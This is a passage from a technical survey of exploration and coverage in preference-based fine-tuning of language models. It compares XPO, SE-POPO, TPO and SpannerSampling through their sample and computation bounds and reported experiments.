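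The factor C(π*) comes from the waiting argument, applied to estimating a response's reward instead of seeing the response once. Take two problems that differ only in the reward of one rare response, which is optimal in one of them. That response appears in about n/C(π*) of n samples. Detecting a reward difference of Δ takes about 1/Δ² noisy observations, so any learner needs about C(π*)/Δ² samples to tell which problem it faces, however it uses the data. The factor A, taken literally, makes the formula useless for language models, since A would be 10^470. The formula assumes that a judgment about one response reveals nothing about any other. The version by Zhao and colleagues replaces the count of responses with the complexity of the class of possible reward functions, which can be far smaller.

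The necessity result is specific to the penalty. In the 2026 paper on forward KL, Zhao and colleagues prove that single-policy concentrability is also sufficient under that penalty, but their lower bound contains no coverage factor, so whether it is necessary remains open. With a χ² penalty, which penalizes the squared deviation of the density ratio from 1, the 2025 paper finds that the number of samples needed doesn't depend on coverage. This is because the penalty limits how much the optimum can favor rare responses, not because the learner gets better at finding them. The optimum's density ratio can't exceed 1 + 1/β, which is 11 at β = 0.1, compared with 22,000 under reverse KL. A behavior with a one-in-a-million probability could therefore rise to at most 11 in a million, so a learner could ignore it and lose almost nothing.

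### What the lower bounds leave open

All these lower bounds are worst cases, built from responses that have nothing in common. Language models share parameters across responses, so feedback on one can change the probability of another that was never sampled. Song and colleagues give a small example with three equally likely responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the data compare only the middle response with one of the ends, and the middle one wins. If training makes the middle response twice as likely as the loser, the linear model must also make the unseen end twice as likely as the middle. The probabilities go from a third each to 1/7 for the loser, 2/7 for the middle response and 4/7 for the unseen end. Only the unseen response becomes more likely, and even the winner of every comparison becomes less likely than before. Whether this helps depends on whether the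 reward follows the features, since the update would raise the unseen response's probability just as much if that response were bad.

The other restriction is on how the learner collects its data. The offline bounds apply when the data come from the reference model, and the theorem about online DPO applies to a learner that judges whatever its current policy produces. Neither applies to a learner that chooses which responses to show the judge. In the two-response problem, sampling each response half the time covers every policy to within a factor of 2, so coverability is at most 2 however small β is. A learner that compared responses a and b in every round could tell a 62 percent win rate from an even one in about 200 comparisons, with roughly a 5 percent chance of error. At β = 0.01, online DPO can make hundreds of times as many comparisons without sampling a once. Choosing the neglected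 response is trivial when there are only two, but with 10^470 responses the learner also needs a way to tell which neglected ones are worth judging.

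## The view that deliberate exploration removes the need for coverage

A learner must use what it knows about its policy class Π, the set of models that training could produce, to decide which neglected responses are worth judging. If the models in Π mostly give the same responses, the learner can tell them apart with a few well-chosen comparisons. It may have to test them one at a time if each gives responses that no other model gives. Advocates of deliberate exploration argue that this variety within Π determines how many judgments a learner needs, rather than the reference model's coverage.

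### Coverability

Coverability measures that variety. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it two years before some of the same researchers proved the theorem about online DPO. Theorists already knew that offline learning works when the data come from a distribution with low concentrability. The 2022 paper asked what follows if such a distribution merely exists and the learner doesn't know what it is. Coverability is the concentrability of the best possible distribution μ. For a single prompt,

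C_cov(Π) = min over μ of [ max over π in Π and all responses y of π(y)/μ(y) ].

There is an easier way to calculate it. For each response, take the highest probability that any policy in Π gives it, and add up these numbers:

C_cov(Π) = Σ_y max over π in Π of π(y).

The two formulas agree. If every density ratio with respect to μ is at most C, then the highest probability any policy assigns to a response y is at most C·μ(y), so the sum of these highest probabilities over all responses is at most C. Choosing μ in proportion to the highest probabilities makes the sum equal to C. With several prompts, coverability is the average of this sum over prompts.

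For the two-response problem, the sum gives the limit of 2 mentioned earlier, whereas concentrability is about 268,000 at β = 0.01. In a class of M policies that each always give one response, with no two giving the same one, the highest probability any policy gives each response is 1. Coverability is therefore exactly M, and the best μ gives each response equal probability. If only one of the M responses is good, a learner has to try them more or less one by one, whatever the reference model is.

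Most classes lie between these extremes. Suppose training can change how often a model answers in each of five languages, but not the proportions of responses within each language. A response reaches its highest probability when the model always answers in that response's language, and this probability is its share of the responses in that language. The shares add up to 1 for each language, so coverability is 5, however many responses there are and however rarely the reference model uses one of the languages. Xie and colleagues give a similar example from Atari games, where the screen can show a vast number of images but the game has few underlying states. Coverability then depends on the number of states and actions, not the number of images.

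Their main theorem concerns GOLF, an existing algorithm that always follows the most optimistic estimate consistent with its data. Over T rounds, its total shortfall grows roughly as √(C_cov·T), although it never learns what μ is. They also prove that a weaker condition, the existence of a distribution that covers only the optimal policy, is not enough for online learning. Such a distribution always exists, because the optimal policy covers itself perfectly, so its existence doesn't help a learner find that policy.

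### XPO adds one term to online DPO

GOLF has to search over every estimate that fits the data, which is impractical for a language model. XPO, short for Exploratory Preference Optimization, is the version that Xie and colleagues designed for language models in 2024. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy generates a response y to a prompt, and the reference model generates a second response ỹ to the same prompt.
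2. The judge picks one of them, and the labeled pair joins the dataset.
3. The next policy is the one in Π that minimizes the DPO loss on the whole dataset plus α·Σ log π(ỹ), where the sum runs over all the reference model's responses so far.

With α = 0, this is online DPO with a different source for the second response. A positive α favors policies that make the reference model's responses unlikely, as long as those policies still fit the comparisons.

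This counts as exploration because it applies the principle of optimism, which means acting on the most favorable view of the world that the data still allow. The learner then either gets a high reward or receives judgments that correct its view. By the Gibbs formula, a response's reward minus β times its log density ratio under the optimal policy equals the best attainable score for every response. Any other policy has its own implicit reward, and the same subtraction gives the best score predicted by that reward. If the rewards of the reference model's responses ỹ are held fixed, a lower π(ỹ) means a higher predicted score, so rarely giving these responses amounts to assuming that much better ones are available.

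The two-response problem at β = 0.01 shows the effect. After a first round in which both responses are b, the common one, the reference model and π* have the same DPO loss, but log π(b) is about 0 under the reference model and −37.5 under π*. XPO's extra term therefore makes it switch to π* at once, and the second round compares a with b. Suppose b wins. The loss on that pair is 0.28 higher for π* than for the reference model. If α = 0.0005, the extra term favors π* by a further 0.019 each round, so XPO goes back to the reference model for about a dozen rounds and then tries a again.

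If α is too large, the learner could keep giving a indefinitely even if a were really no better than b. Each comparison between them would then count against π* by 0.031 on average, but at α = 0.001 the extra term is worth 0.0375 per round, which outweighs that evidence. The theoretical guarantee sets α in proportion to 1/√(T·C_cov(Π)), but developers don't know C_cov(Π) and would have to tune α by experiment.

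A judgment reveals only the difference in reward between two responses, so the learner needs a benchmark that stays the same from round to round. The reference model provides this benchmark by supplying the second response. If both responses came from a policy that had settled on one answer, most comparisons would compare that answer with itself. The proof also works if the benchmark is any other fixed policy or a mixture of the policies from earlier rounds.

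### How coverability enters the guarantee

Theorem 3.1 of the XPO paper assumes that Π contains π*, that rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and that no log density ratio in Π exceeds V_max/β in size. With high probability, the best policy from T rounds then falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √(C_cov(Π) · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T),

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a fixed reward range, reaching a shortfall of ε therefore takes about C_cov(Π)·log|Π|/ε² rounds, leaving out logarithmic factors. The size of the class matters little by itself, since doubling it adds only log 2 to log|Π|. Nor does the bound contain an explicit factor exponential in 1/β, whereas the guarantee that Wang and colleagues prove for greedy sampling under Bradley–Terry contains e^(2/β), or 4.9 × 10⁸ at β = 0.1.

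The proof starts from an identity. Write Δ(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y), which is the error in a policy's implicit reward up to a constant. For any policy π,

J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = E_ref[β log π − β log π*] + E_π[Δ] − E_ref[Δ],

where E_ref averages over the reference model's responses and E_π over the policy's own. To check it, note that E_π[Δ] is −J_β(π), and that the remaining terms combine into r − β log(π*/π_ref), which equals J_β(π*) for every response. XPO's extra term keeps the first average low. The last two terms compare the error on the policy's own responses with the error on the reference model's, and each judged pair contains one response of each kind, so the comparisons provide direct evidence about the difference.

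The dataset contains responses from earlier policies, but the identity requires the error on responses from the current one. The current policy may favor responses that earlier policies hardly ever gave, and its implicit reward could be badly wrong about them. Coverability limits how often this can happen. Once policies have given a response substantial probability for a few rounds, the dataset probably contains it, so the implicit rewards of later policies that favor it are less likely to be badly wrong about it.

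The proof makes this precise with a potential argument. It divides each response's current probability by the sum of its probabilities in earlier rounds and a small starting allowance. For each response, these ratios add up to only about log T over T rounds. The response's contribution to the learner's total extrapolation error is at most that sum times its highest probability under any policy in Π. Adding over all responses gives a bound of about C_cov(Π)·log T. The learner can meet an unfamiliar response M times in the class of M fixed responses, but only twice in the two-response problem.

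### Large differences in reward

The factor e^(2R_max) applies to the shortfall, and the number of rounds grows with its square, e^(4R_max). Under Bradley–Terry, R_max = 5 means that the best response beats the worst 99.3 percent of the time. That is ordinary for a question with one correct answer, but it multiplies the bound on the number of rounds by nearly half a billion. Xie and colleagues described exponential dependence on the reward range as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model and noted that all earlier guarantees had it too.

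Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, showed that a learner can avoid needing a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the maximum reward. They trace the problem to comparisons that one response almost always wins. Suppose the reference model's response has reward 0 and the learner wants to know whether a new response has reward 8 or 9. The new response would lose to the reference response 3.4 times in 10,000 if its reward is 8 and 1.2 times if it is 9, so the learner needs roughly 50,000 comparisons to tell which is right. If the learner already has a response with reward 8, it can compare the new one with that. The new response would then win 50 percent of the time if its reward is 8 and 73 percent if it is 9, and about 45 comparisons would be enough. XPO compares new responses with a fixed benchmark,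 so its comparisons become less informative as the policy improves.

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, runs in about R_max stages. In each stage, the second response comes from a fixed opponent, which is the reference model in the first stage and the policy from the previous stage after that. SE-POPO's optimism term favors policies whose implicit reward predicts a high win rate against the opponent, instead of a high score. As long as a response's reward is no more than 1 above the opponent's, its distance from the best reward is at most 20·R_max times its distance from the best win rate, so improving the win rate also improves the reward. When the opponent is too weak for this bound to apply, a stage still produces a policy better than the opponent by a constant amount, so about R_max stages are enough.

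The resulting bound on the number of judgments is proportional to R_max⁷. The table compares the two factors, ignoring constants.

| R_max | Win rate of best response over worst | e^(4R_max), for XPO | R_max⁷, for SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 55 | 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 78,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 10,000,000 |

SE-POPO's main theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in d known features, which is a stronger assumption than XPO's. In the bound, d replaces coverability. An appendix extends the result to more general classes. The theorem also requires a small β and a moderate KL divergence between the reward-maximizing policy and the reference model. If that policy always gives one response, and the reference model gives it with probability p, the divergence is log(1/p), which is only 13.8 for a one-in-a-million response. Poor coverage by the reference model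 therefore enters the bound only through a logarithm multiplied by β.

### How large is coverability for a language model?

Theorem 3.1 replaces concentrability with coverability, so it helps only if coverability is much smaller. Xie and colleagues give two general upper limits on coverability. One is e^(V_max/β), the worst possible coverage by the reference model under their assumptions, and the other is the number of possible responses, which is 10^470 for 100 tokens. They expect the true value to be far lower when the policies in Π resemble one another or spread their probability widely, but they report no estimate for the models they trained. Computing coverability directly would require finding, for each possible response, the model in Π that makes it most likely.

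The benefit of deliberate exploration depends on the policy class Π. Suppose Π contains the optimal policy for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. A response with reference probability p gets its highest probability when it alone is rewarded, as in the one-in-a-million example. That highest probability is about p·e^(1/β) when p is well below e^(−1/β). At β = 0.1, e^(−1/β) is about one in 22,000, and most paragraph-length responses are far less likely than that. If the reference model spreads nearly all its probability over such responses, their highest probabilities add up to about e^(1/β), or 22,000. Concentrability has the same upper limit, so the theorem gives deliberate exploration no advantage in this case.

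Coverability is therefore low only if the class rules out most reward functions, as does the class that could change only the language of a response. A more general version of Theorem 3.1 replaces coverability with the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which measures how wrong an implicit reward can be on new responses after fitting the old ones. For rewards linear in d features, this coefficient is at most about d, even with 10^470 possible responses. The important question for real models is therefore whether a judgment about one response reveals much about others, which neither theorem resolves.

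### Finding the optimistic policy

The guarantee for XPO also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimizer in every round. The DPO part of the objective is convex for simple log-linear policies, but the extra term makes the full objective non-convex. Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimize as β shrinks, although deliberate exploration is supposed to help most when β is small.

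In the two-response problem, an exact minimizer reaches π* after one round, but gradient descent starting from the reference model barely moves at first. If the only adjustable number is the log-odds of a, the initial slope of log π(b) is equal in size to the probability of a, which is 3.7 in a million at β = 0.01. The slope steepens as a becomes more common, so gradient descent would eventually reach π*, but it needs more steps the rarer a is at the start. In this example the learner needs fewer judgments but more computation.

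*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that a related family of exploration bonuses, which researchers add when fitting the reward, can fail to produce optimism under a KL penalty.

### Experiments with exploration

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using three large batches of comparisons and another model as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, the starting model's length-corrected win rate was 9.1 percent. Iterative DPO, which is online DPO with large batches, raised it to 27.3 percent, and XPO raised it to 29.4 percent. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the win rates were 9.4 percent for the starting model, 24.9 percent for iterative DPO and 27.2 percent for XPO. They caution that changing the random seed can shift win rates by three or four points, so XPO's lead of about two points over iterative DPO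 could be noise.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a different judge, and XPO again beat iterative DPO by about two points on AlpacaEval 2, 38.2 percent to 36.1. SE-POPO scored 40.1 percent. When the judge used in training scored the models on held-out prompts, the three methods were within a point of each other, with iterative DPO at 72.4 percent, XPO at 73.0 and SE-POPO at 73.3. Both exploratory methods also produced slightly longer responses, because making earlier responses less likely tends to make a model write longer ones.

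The same paper tested its objection to XPO's fixed benchmark by training iterative DPO with the second response drawn from either the current policy or the reference model. After three iterations, the win rate over the starting model was 91.2 percent when both responses came from the current policy and 89.4 percent when one came from the reference model. The text reports a much larger difference in average reward, also in favor of the current policy, but the table shows the reverse for the third iteration, apparently because two entries are swapped.

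None of these experiments measured whether exploration led a model to responses that were rare under its reference model. The largest reported saving in judgments doesn't depend on reaching such responses. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used fewer than 20,000 simulated judgments to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. It did this partly by sampling sixteen responses from the current model and showing the judge the pair whose comparison was most uncertain.

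### Borrowing coverage from imperfect reward models

Another way to reach neglected responses is to take them from a policy trained for a different reward. Developers often have imperfect substitutes for human judgment, such as automatic scores for summaries or the opinions of a larger model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, use coverage to decide which substitute to trust. They measure how well a policy π covers the optimum by averaging the density ratio π*/π over the optimal policy's responses, and prove that

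E_π*[π*/π] ≤ 1 + κ · (J_β(π*) − J_β(π))/β,

where κ is roughly e^(2R_max/β). A policy with a score close enough to the optimum must therefore cover the optimum well. The result follows from the identity in which a policy's shortfall equals β times its KL divergence from π*, together with a limit on density ratios.

With a penalty, a learner can seek good coverage by looking for a high score, so collecting data from the best available policy also helps exploration. Without one, a high score doesn't guarantee good coverage, because a policy that always gives the second-best response can have almost the highest reward and still never give the best one.

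This reasoning is weaker when β is small, because the constant κ is then large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, κ is 9.3, and any policy within 0.11 of the optimum has a coefficient of at most 2. At β = 0.1, κ is about 4.9 × 10⁸, and the same guarantee requires a shortfall below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The coefficient itself, and not just the bound on it, can be large near the optimum. In the one-in-a-million example at β = 0.1, the reference model's score is within about 0.002 of the optimum, but its coefficient is about 465.

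Their algorithm, TPO, runs an ordinary exploring learner such as XPO in some rounds and, in the others, collects data from the candidate policy with the highest estimated score. The candidates are the optimal policies for the substitute rewards and a policy trained offline on all the judgments so far. After a number of rounds that depends on κ, TPO's total shortfall grows as √T with no coverability factor. If the average shortfall falls as 1/√T, reaching 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ takes more than 10¹⁹ rounds, so at β = 0.1 the improvement would come far too late to matter.

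A simpler version of TPO collects data from whichever candidate has the highest win rate against the current policy. Huang and colleagues tested it on news summarization, training T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model, and using a reward model as the judge. The substitutes were two automatic measures of similarity to human summaries and two larger T5 models. After three iterations, its policy beat iterative DPO without substitutes 54.0 percent of the time. It won 50.6 percent of the time against a policy trained using only the best substitute, T5-large, so its main advantage was that it did not require knowing in advance which substitute was best. By the third iteration, none of the substitutes could beat the model being trained, so the algorithm went back to sampling from that model.

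## The view that coverage limits computation rather than data

An exploring learner can reduce the number of reward requests it makes and still need a lot of computation to find responses worth judging. Foster and colleagues measure data by the number of responses whose reward the learner requests, and computation by the number of draws from a model. Poor coverage necessarily increases the number of draws but can leave the number of reward requests unchanged.

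Online DPO needs a judgment on every response it draws, so drawing until a rare response appears also uses up judgments. XPO needs far fewer judgments, but its guarantee does not limit computation. The distinction between judgments and computation matters most when judgments are hard to obtain, for example when they take an expert's time or a long run of a proof checker.

Their theorems use numerical rewards. Switching to comparisons changes little in their algorithm except the loss for fitting rewards, but it adds a factor exponential in R_max to the bound on the number of judgments, as in XPO's bound.

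### Linear policies and sampling oracles

A theorem about computation has to specify what the learner can do with a model. Foster and colleagues study linear softmax policies, in which every response has a vector φ(x, y) of d features and every policy has a parameter vector θ of the same length:

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β),

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. This is the Gibbs formula with a linear reward, so the class contains π* whenever the true reward is linear in the features. It is a simplified picture of training only the last layer of a network.

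The learner doesn't know the features or the reference probabilities in advance, so it has to call a sampling oracle, which returns one response and its features. A weak oracle samples only from the reference model, while a strong oracle samples from π_θ for any θ the learner chooses, including every model that training could produce. The lower bounds hold even with the strong oracle, and the main algorithm needs only the weak one.

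### A lower bound on draws

Theorem 2.1 assumes rewards between 0 and 1, parameter vectors of length at most 1, and Y possible responses. Suppose an algorithm reliably gets close to the optimum on every such problem with C(π*) at most C*. Then it must either ask for the rewards of at least Y/8 responses or make a number of draws of at least the order of

min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C*}.

Judging an eighth of 10^470 responses is impossible, so the number of draws must grow with the coverage coefficient until one of the other two terms determines it instead.

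The proof uses a single prompt for which only one hidden response, y*, earns a reward. The reference model gives y* with probability p, a null response with probability 1 − p, and never gives any other response. The feature vector of y* is a unit vector θ* pointing in a random direction, and every other response has a feature vector of zero. The construction sets p to the larger of 1/C* and e^(−1/(2β)), so at β = 0.05, p can be as low as one in 22,000. The optimal policy would still give y* almost every time.

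Once the learner has seen y*, a single judgment reveals its value. There are two ways to find it:

- The learner can pay for coverage by drawing from the reference model until y* appears, which takes about 22,000 draws on average.
- It can search for a parameter vector θ that makes y* common. Choosing θ multiplies the odds of y* by exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β), so θ* itself would produce y* on almost every draw.

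The search fails in high dimensions because a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ*. To make y* as likely as the null response, θ would need an inner product with θ* of about ½. With 4,096 features, the chance that a random unit vector has an inner product that large is below 10^−222. Draws that return the null response barely narrow the search. The learner did not face this difficulty in the two-response problem where online DPO failed, because it had only two policies to try.

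The term exp(β²d/2) understates the difficulty. With 4,096 features and β = 0.05 it is only 167, because the proof counts a direction as a success whenever its inner product with θ* exceeds β. A tighter calculation, which averages over random directions, shows that guessing θ multiplies the chance of drawing y* by at most about exp(1/(2β²d)), which is 1.05 here. The same construction therefore requires on the order of 20,000 draws.

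The term exp(1/(2β)) reflects how rare the construction can make y* while keeping it valuable. The optimum scores at least 1 − β·log(1/p), which is ½ when p is e^(−1/(2β)). If y* were much rarer, a learner could come close to the best score without finding it.

### SpannerSampling

The lower bound does not rule out an algorithm for which poor coverage increases only the number of draws. SpannerSampling, also from Foster and colleagues, is such an algorithm and works in two phases.

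In the first phase, the algorithm collects a small set of informative pairs, called a spanner. For each prompt, it draws pairs of responses from the reference model and computes the difference v between their feature vectors. It queries rewards for a pair only if v is unfamiliar, meaning that √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) exceeds a threshold ν, and otherwise discards the pair. The matrix Σ is the sum of vvᵀ over the pairs already queried, plus a small multiple of the identity.

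Suppose every feature difference is a unit vector along one of d axes. After n judged pairs on an axis, another pair on that axis has an unfamiliarity of about 1/√n. With a threshold ν of 0.1, the learner stops requesting judgments on that axis after about 100 pairs, so it needs about 100·d judged pairs in total, however many pairs it draws. For general features, the limit is about d/ν² judged pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

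Coverage determines how many responses the learner needs to draw from the reference model in this phase. If some kind of response makes up 10 percent of the optimal policy's output and C(π*) is 1,000, it must make up at least one in 10,000 of the reference model's responses. A learner that draws many times 10,000 responses will probably find one of that kind.

In the second phase, the algorithm repeatedly fits a linear reward to all the judgments it has collected, samples from the policy that this reward implies, and collects more rewards. It uses rejection sampling, drawing responses from the reference model and keeping each with a probability proportional to its density ratio. The number of draws per kept response is about the largest density ratio, which could be enormous if the fitted reward greatly overestimated a rare response.

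To prevent this, SpannerSampling truncates the reward. It draws a comparison response from the reference model and treats the comparison and candidate responses as having equal rewards if the difference between their features is unfamiliar. For familiar differences, ν is small enough that the error in the fitted reward is at most β, which changes exp(r/β) by at most a factor of e. For most prompts and comparison responses, the sampling policy's density ratios are then at most 2e²·C(π*), or about 15·C(π*). This keeps the computation needed for rejection sampling proportional to the coverage coefficient.

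Leaving out constants and logarithms, reaching a shortfall of ε takes

- R_max²·d²/(β·min{ε, β}) judgments;
- C(π*)·(R_max²/β²) draws, times the square of the number of judgments.

If C(π*) rises from 100 to 10,000, the first bound stays the same and the second grows a hundredfold. For small ε, the number of judgments grows as 1/(βε), compared with 1/ε² for XPO.

These bounds are far from practical. With 10 features, R_max = 1, β = ε = 0.1 and C(π*) = 100, the formulas give 10,000 judgments and a trillion draws. With 4,096 features, they give 1.7 billion judgments. Foster and colleagues leave open whether better algorithms could reduce the computation.

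The algorithm also needs a value for C(π*) in advance, which developers don't have. It outputs a sampling procedure rather than a retrained model, and this procedure needs on the order of C(π*) draws from the reference model for every response. Imitation learning can turn the procedure into an ordinary linear softmax policy, but this requires another stage of training.

### Why changing the training objective is not enough

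Changing the loss, as XPO does, is much simpler than running SpannerSampling, but Theorem 4.1 shows that no method of this kind can be efficient in general. The theorem covers "proper" algorithms, in which every judged response is an unfiltered sample from some linear softmax policy. Online DPO and XPO are both proper, as is any method that explores only by changing the loss used to choose its next linear softmax policy. SpannerSampling isn't proper, because it discards some responses before they are judged and samples from truncated policies.

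The theorem assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, a standard but unproved conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. If the hypothesis holds, no proper algorithm can keep the number of judgments polynomial in d and 1/β while also keeping the number of draws and the running time polynomial in d and e^(1/β). SpannerSampling meets both limits, because C(π*) is at most e^(1/β) when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

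The proof starts from a hard problem called Max-k-DNF. Each clause lists required values for up to k yes-or-no variables, and the task is to choose values that satisfy as many clauses as possible. Foster and colleagues turn each clause into a response and each choice of values into a parameter vector θ. Unless θ satisfies a large share of the clauses, π_θ gives almost all its probability to a null response, which gives no information about the reward. Unless a proper learner with few judgments solves the problem approximately, it will use nearly all of them on the null response. SpannerSampling can draw many responses, discard the null ones and use its judgments on the rest.

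The theorem settles a question that Xie and colleagues left open about XPO's non-convex objective. Under the hypothesis, no efficient procedure can implement the objective for all linear softmax policies. But the theorem concerns worst cases, and gradient descent might still do well on the problems that developers care about. Practical systems can also easily leave the proper class, as the method of Asghari and colleagues already does by filtering responses before judging.

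### From linear policies to real models

Language models aren't linear, and Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms depend on linearity. They call nonlinear policies perhaps the most important question they leave open. They argue that the linear case is still informative because some evidence suggests that fine-tuning a deep network behaves much like training a linear model. The restriction to linear policies doesn't by itself weaken the lower bounds, because a method that works for every policy class must also work for linear ones.

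A more serious objection is that the oracle in Theorem 2.1 returns only the response and its features, while real models also return the response's log-probability. Foster and colleagues prove that Theorem 4.1 still holds when the learner receives log-probabilities, but they leave open whether Theorem 2.1 does.

Their hidden-response construction would fail there. The probability of the null response under π_θ depends on ⟨θ, θ*⟩, even if the learner never draws y*. A learner with exact log-probabilities could try one direction for each feature, solve for θ*, and then sample y* directly. With 4,096 features, this takes roughly 4,100 draws instead of about 20,000, and the advantage grows quickly as y* becomes rarer. Other constructions might still give a lower bound.

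This shortcut requires log-probabilities from thousands of different policies, which in practice would mean training thousands of models. Log-probabilities from the reference model alone are much less useful. Rege (2026), in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, considers a learner that starts every response from the beginning but sees the full distribution over the next token at each step. If two possible models differ only after certain partial responses, the learner can't tell them apart until it samples one of those partial responses, and seeing the full distribution along common responses doesn't make it sample rare ones any sooner.

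Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, tested the idea behind the spanner on real models. They drew a large pool of responses, represented each by the average of the model's last-layer hidden states, and repeatedly picked the response least like those already chosen. A verifier checked only the chosen responses. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this selection method improved verifier efficiency by more than 50 percent over random selection on four sets of mathematics and coding problems. It didn't reduce sampling computation, because the learner still had to draw the whole pool. The experiment shows the predicted trade-off, but it didn't vary coverage or test how the number of draws depends on coverage.

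In a separate experiment, Tuyls and colleagues added a similar novelty bonus to the reward in GRPO, without filtering responses before verification. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved as many problems with 80 samples as one trained with ordinary GRPO did with 256. Changing only the training objective can evidently help in practice, which does not contradict a worst-case theorem about linear policies.

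### Restarting from a partial response

Theorem 2.1 treats a response as a single draw, but a language model writes one token at a time, and a developer can make it continue from any partial response. Rege shows how much difference this can make. Suppose one correct response is 41 tokens long, with four options for each token. As long as the response is correct so far, the base model picks the right next token with probability 1/2 and each wrong one with probability 1/6. After any mistake, it picks at random.

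A learner that always starts from the beginning needs at least about 370 billion responses to identify the last token reliably, because it must first get 40 tokens right by chance. A learner that can return to a partial response can sample the first token 141 times, keep the most common one, and repeat this at each step. It recovers the whole response with 95 percent probability after 5,781 single-token samples.

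Rege extends this result to training with a KL penalty, where the reward depends only on the complete response. With restarts, the learner needs one reward query and a number of token samples that grows only slightly faster than linearly with the response's length. Without restarts, but with the same reward, penalty and policy class, a learner with a fixed number of reward queries needs exponentially more draws as length increases. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that uses restarts. Under a further assumption about the optimal policy, the computation it needs depends on coverage of individual tokens.

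Restarts help here because the base model slightly favors the right token at every step, but they don't remove the barrier in general. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves worst-case lower bounds that grow exponentially with length, even when the sampler can continue from any partial response and query an approximate reward model along the way.

### Prompts, hints and tools

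Developers can also reword a prompt, add a hint, give the model a search tool or edit its responses by hand. Theorem 2.1 allows the learner to submit any response to the judge, including one that no model produced, but it assumes the learner has no outside information about which response to submit. A good hint or a human correction supplies that information, so it can avoid the need for so many draws without contradicting the theorem. Neither of the two counts includes the work of finding the hint or writing the correction.

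A general instruction, such as to try a different approach, supplies much less information. It mainly changes the distribution the learner samples from, and the new distribution may cover good responses better or worse. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) found both effects. Behavioral instructions raised pass@256 from 51.2 to 54.4 percent for a 1.7-billion-parameter base model but lowered it from 63.3 to 55.8 percent for a 4-billion-parameter one. Even without instructions, more than a fifth of the larger model's samples exceeded the length limit, so the limit may have affected its results more than which solutions it could produce.

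### When judgments depend on coverage too

The claim that coverage need not affect data also depends on whether a judgment about one response helps predict the rewards of others. It does in SpannerSampling, because the reward is linear in features the learner can see. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study problems where it does not. Each prompt has one correct response of N tokens, with k options for each token. The judge reports only whether the whole response is correct, so the learner gains little from a wrong response beyond ruling it out.

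In this setting, they prove that the base model sets a minimum on the number of judgments needed as well as the number of draws. Their measure is the likelihood quantile, which is the probability that the base model gives to the correct response on a prompt where that probability is near the low end of its distribution. If that probability is at most one in a million on 5 percent of prompts, then in the worst case any learner needs at least about a million judgments, up to logarithmic factors, to bring its error well below 5 percent. The learner needs even more judgments when the features only narrowly separate right tokens from wrong ones.

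With richer feedback, the learner needs far fewer judgments. If the judge can check a partial response after every token, the learner can find the correct response one token at a time. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that, for a response of N tokens with k options for each, the worst-case factor in the number of judgments falls from k^N to N·k. With ten options for each of 20 tokens, it falls from 10^20 to 200. The base model then needs to give reasonable probability to each correct next token, which is a much weaker requirement than giving it to the whole response.

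## The view that ordinary online training supplies its own exploration

Online DPO has no exploration bonus, yet in practice it beats offline DPO by a wide margin. Theorists have given two reasons why plain sampling might be enough. First, the KL penalty keeps every candidate for the optimum within a bounded factor of the reference model, so ordinary samples never entirely miss a response that matters. Second, the model gets closer to the optimum as it trains, which makes its samples more informative about the optimum.

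### Faster learning under a KL penalty

Halving the shortfall ε normally takes four times as many judgments, which is why XPO's guarantee contains 1/ε². Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) proved in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that under a reverse-KL penalty, halving a small shortfall takes only twice as many.

If a learner estimates the reward and adopts the Gibbs policy for its estimate, its shortfall is β times the policy's KL divergence from π*. For small errors, this is roughly the variance of the reward error divided by 2β. For example, if π* gives each of two responses half the time at β = 0.1, and the learner overrates one of them by 0.02, it gives that response 55 percent of the time and its shortfall is 0.0005. Halving the error cuts the shortfall to a quarter. Without the KL penalty, the learner would always give the response it rates higher, so an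 error of 0.02 could produce a shortfall of up to 0.02. The mean squared error of a fitted reward falls as 1/n with n judgments, so under the penalty the shortfall falls at the same rate.

No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. Zhao and colleagues show that with N candidate reward functions, a learner needs at least about log N/(βε) judgments when ε is below β, and log N/ε² when ε is above β.

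Their algorithm gets close to this minimum by sampling in two stages. It first collects judgments on the reference model's responses, fits a reward and computes the Gibbs policy. It then collects judgments on that policy's responses and refits the reward to all the judgments. The first stage needs about D²·log N/β² judgments and the second about log N/(βε). D² measures coverage. For each pair of candidate reward functions, their largest squared difference on a single response is divided by their average squared difference over the reference model's responses, and D² is the largest of these ratios.

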